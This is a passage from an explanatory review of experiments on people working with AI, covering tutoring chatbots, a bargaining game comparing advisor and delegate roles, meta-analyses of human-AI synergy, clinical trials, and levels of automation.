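| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. If the researchers had measured only practice scores, they would have concluded that both chatbots were very successful.

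Pupils might have done worse in the exam because the chatbot taught them wrong methods, or because they copied its answers without learning anything. To find out which, the researchers gave the ordinary chatbot each practice problem ten times. It was right only 51% of the time. On problems it always solved correctly, it raised pupils' practice scores by about 36 percentage points. On problems where it always made a logical error, pupils scored about 9 points lower than the control group. But these logical errors had no clear effect on pupils' scores on the matching exam questions. Pupils therefore seem to have copied the answers, right or wrong, without learning the method.

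The pupils' messages fit this explanation. Those with the ordinary chatbot mostly asked only for the answer, while those with the tutor more often asked for help or tried a solution themselves. Pupils had a good reason to copy because practice scores counted towards their final grades. The harm might be smaller where only the exam counts.

Pupils did not notice the effect. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. Asking people how much they learned therefore cannot replace testing them.

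*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar effect in adults after a single short task. Researchers gave 354 people 15 fraction problems, and 191 of the people had an AI assistant that would provide the solution on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. People who had used the AI performed worse on these and were less persistent.

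The researchers measured persistence by how often people skipped a problem. They argue that this reflects motivation and not ability, because a wrong answer carried no penalty. That claim seems too strong, since people are also more likely to skip a problem they don't know how to solve. Suddenly removing the assistant may also have had its own effect, because only the AI group lost something they had been relying on. A test announced in advance and given a few days later would help separate a lasting loss of skill from annoyance at losing the assistant.

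## Experiments that test several designs on one task

A company deciding whether to use an AI as an adviser or let it act on its own needs to know which works better. Separate studies can't easily settle this, because they differ in tasks, models, participants and pay as well as in design. For example, these differences make it hard to compare an experiment in which people who could hand photographs to an AI gained about 2 points of accuracy with one in which doctors who could consult GPT-4 gained 7 to 10. Researchers can remove these differences by keeping the task and the model the same, changing only the AI's role, and assigning the roles at random. Any systematic difference in results then comes from the role or from something that goes with it, such as the time it takes to read advice.

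### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 243 people, who bargained in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one at random to make the swap. The game ends after nine turns, and players earn a bonus based on how much their chips have gained in value.

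A swap can benefit both sides because players value the chips differently. Suppose Ann values blue chips at 20 cents, Ben values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If Ann gives Ben five blue chips for five green ones, she gains $1.50 and he gains $2.00. A group's score is its total gain divided by the largest total gain it could have reached if the players had known one another's values and no one ended up worse off. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced the game and found that people without AI scored 0.54 on the four-colour version.

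In the new experiment, each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

- **Advisor.** The AI recommends a move and gives its reasons. The player can submit the move, change it or ignore it.
- **Coach.** The player drafts a move, and the AI comments on it before the player submits it.
- **Delegate.** The AI makes the move itself. The player can read its reasons but cannot veto the move.

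The Advisor and the Coach are both advice designs, but the AI goes first in the Advisor and the person goes first in the Coach. The Delegate is a delegation design. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with nearly the same prompt. On every turn, players chose whether to use the AI or make the move alone, and the other players could not tell which they had chosen.

The instructions did not mention how well the AI played. When copies of it played one another in a simulation, they scored 0.595, compared with 0.537 for people without AI. Zhu and colleagues describe this as superhuman. But if the reported margins of 0.024 are standard errors and the samples are independent, the difference has a p-value of about 0.09, so the AI may not have been much better than the people it was helping.

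### What people preferred, used and gained

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Proposals for which players used it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Responses for which players used it | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Change in group score compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |

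The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI in future games. Those who chose the Advisor often said that it was useful or that they wanted to stay in charge. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

More than twice as many players preferred the Advisor as preferred the Delegate, yet players used the Delegate for almost as many proposals. The survey question allowed only one answer, so it could not show whether the Delegate was a close second choice for many people. A company that relied on the survey alone might wrongly conclude that few people would use the Delegate.

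Adding the changes to the no-AI score gives about 0.54 with the Advisor, 0.56 with the Coach and 0.62 with the Delegate. Synergy, measured against the AI playing alone, was about −0.05, −0.03 and +0.03. None of these differences is large relative to its margin of error.

### Testing the Delegate's advantage

Zhu and colleagues call the Delegate's gain of 0.084 suggestive. Its p-value was 0.033, below the usual 0.05 threshold, but rose to 0.10 after they corrected for comparing three roles with the no-AI baseline. With three independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 14%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction they used accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

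They also point out that the Delegate had a positive effect at every level of analysis, including a gain of 0.028 in individual scores. This adds little to the group result. A group's score is the sum of its three players' scores, so an average gain of 0.028 per player is the same result as a gain of 0.084 per group.

Another weakness is that the no-AI baseline came from the earlier study by Qian and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues say that recruitment, pay rates and the interface were the same in both studies, but the two papers describe different payments. The earlier players received $4 for two games plus their gain from one of them, while the later players received $10 for three games plus their average gain. The size of the baseline is also unclear, because Zhu and colleagues' analysis lists 72 groups without AI, but only 24 groups in the earlier study played the four-colour version.

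Practice may matter too. In the new experiment, groups averaged 0.556 in their first game, 0.557 in their second and 0.611 in their third. The rise from the second game to the third could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but players in the baseline study had no third game in which to improve.

The same groups played with all three roles in random order, so comparing the roles with one another avoids these problems. Groups scored 0.078 higher with the Delegate than with the Advisor. Judging by the reported spread of scores, that is about 2.4 standard errors, or a p-value of roughly 0.02 before correction and 0.05 after. A regression on individual scores, which also accounts for how often players and their opponents used the AI, found no clear difference (p = 0.28). The evidence that the Delegate did better than the Advisor is therefore moderate at best.

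Even in this comparison, the designs differ in time pressure as well as in who makes the decision. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took about 10.5 seconds to respond. With the Advisor, they had to wait, read the recommendation and decide what to do with it. With the Coach, they also had to draft a proposal first. With the Delegate, they had nothing left to do. Time pressure could have discouraged people from using the Advisor and the Coach, or made them use the advice badly. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the clock while the AI works, or adding an equal delay to the Delegate.

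### Offering the AI and using it

The changes in group score measure the effect of offering each kind of help, whether or not players used it. In the Delegate games, 35% of players never used the AI for a proposal. To estimate the effect of using it, Zhu and colleagues divided the average individual gain by the share of players who did:

0.028 / 0.646 ≈ 0.043

As in the peer-support trial on TalkLife, this assumes that the offer doesn't affect people who ignore it. That is reasonable when people write their replies separately, but in a bargaining game, one player's proposal affects what the others can trade, so a player can benefit from the AI without using it.

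The scores suggest that this matters. Players who did not use the Delegate for any proposal averaged 0.218, which is 0.039 above the baseline study's average of 0.179. Those who used it averaged 0.201, or 0.022 above the baseline. The calculation attributes everyone's gain to the users, so its result is about twice the difference observed for them. Zhu and colleagues also caution that 0.043 combines the effect of a player's own delegation with the effect of other players' delegation.

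The non-users may have gained because good bargainers were less interested in help, or their gain could be due to chance (p = 0.054 before correction, 0.16 after). The result therefore doesn't show that players do best when only their opponents use the AI. Researchers could test this by randomly requiring some members of a group to delegate and others to play alone.

For an organisation deciding whether to provide a tool, the effect of offering it is usually more useful to know than the effect of using it, because some employees will ignore the tool, as some participants did. The effect of using it matters more when the organisation can make the tool compulsory.

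### Did people dilute the AI's proposals?

Zhu and colleagues think the Advisor and the Coach failed to help because people acted as a "human filter" on the AI's ideas. Players submitted 71% of the Advisor's recommended proposals unchanged. When they changed one, they made the trade smaller 49% of the time and larger 37% of the time. The Coach had even less influence. Only 31% of players changed a proposal after its comments, and players kept their first decision to accept or decline a trade 96% of the time. Qian and colleagues had found that people tend to offer about as many chips as they ask for, which seems fair but can miss larger gains.

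If filtering explains the results, the Delegate's advantage should come from the proposals made with AI. The table shows the two traders' average combined gain per accepted trade, with the number of trades in brackets.

| | Proposal made with AI | Player's own proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor games | $3.20 (158) | $2.68 (157) |
| Coach games | $2.90 (157) | $2.75 (200) |
| Delegate games | $3.29 (160) | $3.11 (186) |

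The explanation fits the Coach reasonably well, since proposals made with its help were only slightly better than players' own. It fits the Advisor poorly, because proposals made with the Advisor led to almost as many trades as the Delegate's, and the trades were nearly as good. Multiplying the average gains per trade by the number of trades gives a total gain of about $926 in the Advisor games and $1,105 in the Delegate games. Proposals made with AI account for only about $21 of the $179 difference. The other $158, or 88%, comes from proposals players made themselves, and editing the AI's suggestions can't explain that.

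Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's trades improved the game for everyone. But the Advisor's trades were about as good and as numerous, so they should have had a similar effect. The researchers acknowledge this and say that differences between the people who chose to play alone probably explain part of the result. Players in the Delegate games might also have kept the turns where they saw a good trade and handed over the rest. Such skilful delegation was rare in the photograph experiments.

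### Dividing photographs between people and AI

The bargaining experiment compares roles across whole games, but an organisation could also use different roles for different cases. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) develops a mathematical model of when to use the AI alone, a person alone, or a person with AI advice. The paper calls the AI working alone "automation" and the person with advice "augmentation", so augmentation there means a way of working, not the gain C − H.

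The best choice depends partly on how well people use advice. Let *a* again be the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and *s* the rate at which they keep their own when only they are right. Let R be the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The derivations by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta imply that a person with advice does better than either party alone when:

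(1 − s) / a < R < s / (1 − a)

If *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.7, advice is the best arrangement when *R* is between 0.5 and 1.75. For a person who is right 60% of the time, that range corresponds to an AI that is right between about 43% and 72% of the time. The person should work alone if the AI is less accurate than that, and the AI should work alone if it is more accurate. If *a* and *s* are both 0.5, the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. Both limits are then 1, so advice is never the best arrangement.

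The researchers applied the model to a 2019 experiment in which online workers classified 100 photographs. One group of 146 worked alone, and another 160 saw a label suggested by an AI that was right on 77 of the photographs. The researchers sampled from these answers to simulate different ways of dividing the work. The table shows the improvement over having one person classify each photograph alone.

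| Arrangement | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone on every photograph | +8.9 points |
| A person with AI advice on every photograph | +11.7 points |
| Best mixture of arrangements | +19.5 points |

Advice on every photograph produced a synergy of about 3 points (11.7 − 8.9), but the mixture did much better. In the mixture, the AI classified the 64 photographs it was most certain about, one person with AI advice classified each of the next 16, and groups of about four people working without AI classified each of the 20 hardest. This took the same number of human answers as having one person classify each photograph.

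Most of the gain, 16.9 points, came from letting the AI replace people on photographs that suited it. Moving the freed workers to harder photographs added 3.0 points, and advice subtracted 0.4. Dividing the work also helped more than advice did in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

A third group of 152 people also saw how certain the AI was, which might have made the advice more useful. They followed wrong advice less often but also followed right advice slightly less often, and their accuracy was almost the same as that of the group that saw only the label.

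No one worked under the mixed arrangement, and people who receive only the hardest photographs may tire or lose interest. Its advantage also depends on the AI not being far better than the people. In a version of the simulation where it was, the mixed arrangement gained 25.6 points and the AI alone gained 25.9. The classifier dates from 2016, so a current model might well be closer to this case.

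These results also allow a rough comparison with the delegation experiments by Fügener and colleagues, which used the same classifier on the same kind of task. Each figure is relative to people working alone in the same experiment:

| Who decides which photographs | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| People choose which photographs to hand to the AI | +2.4 points |
| People decide all of them, with AI advice | +11.7 points |
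| The AI passes uncertain photographs to people (simulated) | +15.4 points |

In the photograph experiments, advice did much better than delegation, whereas in the bargaining game only the Delegate showed any sign of a benefit. This may be because people can check a suggested label against the picture, but can't easily check whether a proposed trade is the best available. The photograph experiments took place a year apart with different participants, so some of the difference between advice and delegation may have other causes.

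### Consulting, drafting and acting

People's willingness to use an AI may depend on its role even when they know nothing about its performance. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision.

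One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisers might reply as follows:

- Keep the family time, because being there for your children is how you care for them.
- Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your children.

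Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. In 40% of choices, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option they were inferred not to prefer. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their inferred decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative view based on values they share. But only one of the three advisers recommended the other option, so the result would look the same if people chose an adviser they agreed with and the inference was wrong 40% of the time.

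The comparison of roles does not depend on that inference. For each of six new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, participants said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They also read five messages from friends asking for advice and chose whether to let an adviser draft the reply, which they could edit before sending. Participants chose no adviser in 12% of cases when asked whom to consult, 27% when asked about drafting and 38% when asked who could act for them.

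The increase of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 32) between consulting and acting is the most informative result, because both questions covered the same six tasks. The drafting figure came from different tasks, so its difference from the other two may be partly due to the tasks rather than the AI's role. People were about as unwilling to let an adviser act on personal matters (37%) as on decisions affecting others (40%).

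All of these choices were hypothetical, so no adviser acted for anyone, and participants did not see how the advisers would handle the new tasks. In the bargaining game, where choices affected people's pay, players declined the Advisor's help on 45% of proposals and the Delegate's on 52%, a small difference. People may be more reluctant to delegate in a survey than in practice, and they may also care much more about an apology than about a few coloured chips.

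### Comparisons still missing

Both studies of preferences found that people would rather keep the right to make the final decision, although many gave it up at least some of the time. The performance studies don't support a single ranking of the designs, but they suggest that letting the AI decide some cases alone can work better than having a person review every case.

The bargaining experiment tests two kinds of advice and one kind of delegation. It doesn't test escalation or multi-round collaboration, since the Coach comments on a draft but can't discuss it. The photograph experiments only simulate escalation, but Agarwal and colleagues compared advice with escalation using real participants in their fact-checking experiment. Wolczynski and colleagues compared an AI that always gave advice with one that sometimes abstained. Because the AI abstained at random, their experiment can't measure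 the benefit of a good rule for abstaining.

None of these experiments compares an open conversation with delegation or escalation on the same task. Researchers could make this comparison by adding two AI roles to the bargaining game. In one, the AI would make the moves it was confident about and leave the others to the player. In the other, the player and the AI would discuss each move before making it. The clock would have to stop while the AI responded, or the conversation would use up most of the turn.

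## What pooled results show and what pooling hides

Few experiments compare designs on the same task, so most general claims about people working with AI rest on meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. Combining them requires a common scale, because one experiment may report the percentage of X-rays read correctly and another the minutes needed to write a letter.

### Putting different outcomes on one scale

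The usual solution is to divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores within each group vary. Suppose 20 doctors working alone average 60% and another 20 with AI average 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. The difference is 0.5 standard deviations. In small samples this ratio tends to come out slightly too large, and Hedges' g corrects for that. If N is the total number of people:

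g ≈ (difference between averages / standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

Here g is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When a lower number is better, researchers reverse the sign. If the AI cut task time from 10 minutes to 8, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, g would also be 0.49.

The same gain in accuracy can produce different values of g, because g divides the gain by the spread of scores, which depends partly on how many questions each person answers. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the AI adds 5 points. If everyone answers 15 questions, luck widens the spread of scores to about 14 points and g is about 0.35. With 500 questions, the spread is about 8 points and g is about 0.61. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2024 meta-analysis, which includes experiments with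 as few as 15 images and as many as 500, does not account for this.

Many experiments also produce several effects. If researchers compare three versions of an AI with one control group, and that group happens to contain weak participants, all three effects will look too large. Treating these effects as independent would make the average seem more certain than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which distinguishes sampling error, differences between effects within an experiment, and differences between experiments.

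### The 2024 results and their successor

The 2024 meta-analysis was the first large synthesis of this research. In October 2026 the same team released *AutoAnalysis*, an automated version that covers only generative AI and updates itself. The table shows Hedges' g with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly classifiers and other predictive models | Generative AI |
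| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), from 370 effects | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 effects |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effects |

In both sets of studies, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The sets hardly overlap, which makes their agreement more convincing. The change in synergy from −0.23 to −0.35 could easily be due to chance.

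The two averages for 2026 come from different sets of experiments, because only 54 of the 451 measured the AI working alone. Researchers who include that condition may choose different tasks from researchers who don't.

Average synergy also depends heavily on which tasks researchers pick. In the 2024 data, synergy was +0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons. Weighting the two figures by these counts gives −0.21, close to the published average. If people and the AI had each been better in half of the comparisons, the same calculation would give −0.04.

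Newer results don't support two hopeful signs in the 2024 data. Synergy was +0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, compared with −0.27 on decisions, although the positive figure came from only 34 effects and could have been chance. Synergy also rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from 2023. The average in the newer studies is negative again, even though generative AI is well suited to creative tasks and most of these studies are later ones.

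### An analysis run by AI agents

AI agents carry out nearly all the work in *AutoAnalysis*:

1. **Search.** The team started in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then follows citations to and from every paper that qualifies. By 26 October this had produced 15,495 records.
2. **Screening.** GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, reads the titles and abstracts. It kept 2,403 papers.
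3. **Review and extraction.** GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, looks for the full text, decides whether the paper qualifies and records the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. It kept 420 papers.
4. **Updating.** The process repeats on a schedule, and each new paper that qualifies becomes a starting point for the next search.

At each stage, Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves and had Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, check its own sample of 30. Claude's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and its checks found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

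These samples are too small to rule out serious problems. An auditor who notices every mistake and finds none in 30 papers still can't rule out mistakes in up to about 10% of papers. Missing studies are even harder to detect. Screening rejected about 13,000 records, so if 1% of those qualified, the analysis would lack about 130 papers, and a sample of 30 rejected records would probably contain none of them. The researchers call for larger independent audits.

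People also make mistakes when pooling results. The supplement to the 2024 meta-analysis lists the accuracy of Hemmer and colleagues' photograph-sorting system as 84%. The whole system's accuracy was 80%, and the 84% was people's accuracy on the photographs passed to them. This error roughly doubles the system's apparent synergy.

In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger augmentation. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true gain may be smaller than 0.5 or 0.6. Synergy showed no clear pattern of this kind, but its size is also uncertain. Removing 8 unusual experiments from the 54 in *AutoAnalysis* changed the synergy estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, which was still clearly negative.

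### Relative ability, division of labour and explanations

In *AutoAnalysis*, augmentation was larger when the AI alone was better than people alone, when people and AI handled separate parts of the task, and when the AI explained its output. Synergy was also larger when people and AI divided the work (p = 0.031).

These are associations, because nobody randomly assigned the experiments to have these features. Researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that split easily, or recruit professionals, who gained more from AI than online workers did. The team tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is weak evidence.

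"Division of labour" also covers very different arrangements, though only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had it. In one, physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of a patient's movements before the AI made an assessment. The combination was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone. The third used the photograph-sorting system.

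Augmentation is linked to the AI's relative ability partly because a better AI gives people more right answers to copy. Chance can strengthen the link. If a human-alone group happens to do badly, the AI is more likely to count as the better party, and the gain from adding AI looks larger. The 2024 finding of positive synergy where people were better is harder to dismiss, because a human-alone group that outscores the AI by chance also raises the score that the combination has to beat.

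Explanations made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in that analysis. They suggest that people can use an explanation to judge the AI only if they find out whether the AI was right, and just 10 of the papers included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice.

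With explanations, synergy was 0.30 (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48) when participants also received feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) when they did not. The positive estimate comes from only 24 effects, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some jobs also provide little feedback. A radiologist may never learn whether a report was right, so an experiment without feedback may represent that job quite well.

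### How much results vary around the average

In meta-analysis, I² is the share of variation between results that sampling error can't explain. In *AutoAnalysis* it was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy, and in the 2024 analysis it was 93.8% and 97.7%, respectively.

The 2024 supplement also gives the estimated variance of the true effects, which shows how far apart they are, as I² does not. For synergy, the variance is 1.19, so the standard deviation is about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% are positive. This fits the raw data on decision accuracy, where people working with AI outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). By the same calculation, about 84% of the true effects for augmentation are positive.

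An average synergy of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular hospital or company should combine people with AI. Knowing whether the people or the AI do the task better alone would help much more.

### Speed and quality in trials with doctors

Pooling also treats a gain in speed like a gain in quality, although the two can conflict. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but each case took about two minutes longer. If a meta-analysis combines both outcomes, the lost time offsets part of the gain in scores. The extra time may have been one reason the scores rose.

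The effect on time can also differ between tasks within one experiment. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 doctors either wrote documents from scratch or edited drafts by a language model. Editing took about a minute less than writing from scratch for discharge summaries, though this difference could be due to chance, but it took longer for referrals.

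Time is a particular problem as a measure of synergy. A model can draft a letter in seconds, so a doctor who reads the draft will almost always take longer than the model alone, which counts as negative synergy however well the two work together.

A meta-analysis of one kind of outcome avoids some of this. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 21 comparisons of the creativity of people's ideas with and without generative AI. The gain with AI was 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53), about half the overall figure in *AutoAnalysis*.

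Individual trials with doctors mostly fit the general pattern. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8), so it is uncertain whether GPT-4 helped the doctors (augmentation). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors using GPT-4 therefore scored about 14 points lower than GPT-4 alone, a synergy of about −14 points.

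In 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* of studies of clinicians working with language models. *AutoAnalysis* used those studies as one of its starting points, so the meta-analysis isn't an independent check on it.

### Older models and missing designs

*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so studies of new models enter it late. Results with newer models can be quite different. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. These gains are much larger than in the GPT-4 trials, but rare diseases may suit a language model especially well. Part of the gain may also come from seeing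 each case twice.

If the pattern in the pooled results holds, better models should increase augmentation and make synergy harder to achieve.

The inclusion criteria also affect which designs the averages describe. Both meta-analyses required a human-alone result, and the 2024 one also required an AI-alone result. Advice experiments can easily include a human-alone condition because researchers can take the AI away. Studies of delegation and escalation often compare different ways of handing over a task instead. A test of two rules for when an agent should stop and ask has no natural human-alone condition, and a benchmark with simulated users has no human participants. People may also be unable to do the agent's task alone. The averages are therefore mainly evidence about giving people advice, and provide much less evidence about whether an AI should act alone and call for help.

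### Should people step aside?

Negative synergy could mean that people should leave tasks to the AI wherever it performs better, or that researchers have mostly tested poor ways of combining the two. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the second reading and call for new processes. We can't tell from the averages which reading is right, because both predict a loss when people make the final decision and the AI is better at the task.

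If a person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, their final answers differ from the AI's only when they overrule it. To beat a stronger AI, people must therefore be right in more than half of the cases in which they overrule it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and apply it to seven medical studies, some of which Cabitza and colleagues had used to compare orders of advice. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts the paper reports, and all figures are percentages.

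| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctor right, all disagreements | Doctor right, when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 44 | 46 |
| ECG | 59 | 70 | 66 | 32 | 41 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 32 | 39 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78 | 81 | 80 | 43 | 49 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 55 | 59 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77 | 73 | 80 | 58 | 79 |
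| Spine X-ray | 79 | 78 | 88 | 52 | 83 |

Synergy appeared only in the last three studies, where the doctors alone were better than the AI. In every study, doctors were better than chance at choosing when to overrule the AI, since the last column is always higher than the one before it. On the knee scans, though, the difference was only 2 points.

In the four studies with losses, doctors overruled the AI too often. Campagner and colleagues' own counts show that the doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and simply following the AI would have given better results. This is evidence against Campagner and colleagues' explanation that the losses came from a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

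That supports letting the AI decide. The doctors were still right in 32% to 44% of those disagreements, but that figure can overstate how much their input could add, because even a coin flip is sometimes right when the AI is wrong. On yes/no questions, a coin would be right in 20% of its disagreements with an AI that is 80% accurate, but consulting the coin would not improve on the AI's accuracy.

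Combining people's answers with the AI's can improve decisions only if people's answers contain information that the AI's lack. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this. Researchers work out the best decisions they could make from the AI's answers alone, then from the AI's and people's answers together. If adding people's answers brings no improvement, no way of combining the answers will help, and the AI might as well decide alone. If it does, the way the answers were combined is at least partly responsible for the loss.

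On chest X-rays, with blood tests as the standard, radiologists' reports and each of five AI models contained information that the other lacked, so using the AI alone would have lost some of it. In a study of deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, so they left much of the AI's information unused.

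The same researchers had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two features that people could not interpret, so it could improve their estimates more. With ideal use, it would have reduced the average error by 2.6 percentage points more than the other AI, but in practice its advantage was about 0.3 points.

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues provides evidence for both interpretations. Radiologists did better when they could see the patient's history, which the AI lacked, so they had something to contribute. But they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid such mistakes, the researchers prefer to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. Radiologists would then leave some cases to the AI and decide others, which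 is also a different way of combining the two.

A direct test would start with a task on which the AI outperforms people but people's answers still add information. Researchers would randomly assign people to ordinary advice, advice with feedback after each case, or a division of cases between them and the AI, and compare each arrangement with the AI alone. If feedback or division beat the AI alone, the usual way of giving advice would be at fault. If neither did, even after plenty of practice, the case for letting the AI do that task alone would be much stronger.

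## A shared vocabulary for describing the experiments

Before researchers average the results of two experiments, they need to know whether people and AI worked together in the same way in both. The names of the designs don't reliably show this, because the same term can have different meanings. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta use "augmentation" for a person working with AI advice, while Vaccaro and colleagues use it for a person performing better with AI than alone. "Delegation" can mean that a person hands a task to an AI or that an AI hands one to a person. Several teams have proposed schemes for describing human-AI experiments in common terms, and the oldest is from the 1970s.

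### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-point scale for how much a computer does and how much it leaves to the operator. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the best-known version in 2000:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
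4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Parasuraman and his colleagues also split tasks into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level of automation. Software that outlines a suspicious patch on an X-ray, for example, automates much of the analysis but none of the decision.

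The scale describes well who has the right to make the final decision. Most advice experiments are at level 4. The Delegate in the bargaining game is at level 7, because players could read the AI's reasons but could not veto its move. But the scale ignores the order of events, so a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate before answering and one who sees it afterwards are both at level 4. An escalation system also has no single level. The wildlife AI decides alone on about 99% of pictures, and on the rest it gives people either no help or a suggestion, depending on the message.

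The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises a long dispute about such scales. Critics object that the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and give each a fixed job. Defenders reply that the level can change during a task, and that the scales precisely define vague terms like "semi-autonomous".

If the level of automation can change, a description also has to include who changes it. Researchers call automation *adaptable* when the person sets the level and *adaptive* when the system does. An adaptive system might take over at fixed times, after a critical event or when the person's performance drops. In the few studies that compare the two, adaptable automation has generally led to better performance and a lower workload, though an operator can be too busy to change the level. Delegation is adaptable and most escalation is adaptive. Alibaba's customer service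 used both, because either an algorithm or the worker could end the agent's part in a chat.

### Building blocks and seven patterns

Gomez and colleagues describe an experiment as a sequence of small steps. Each step, which they call a building block, pairs an action with its output and names the party that performs it. There are eight main actions:

- **Predict:** give an answer to the task.
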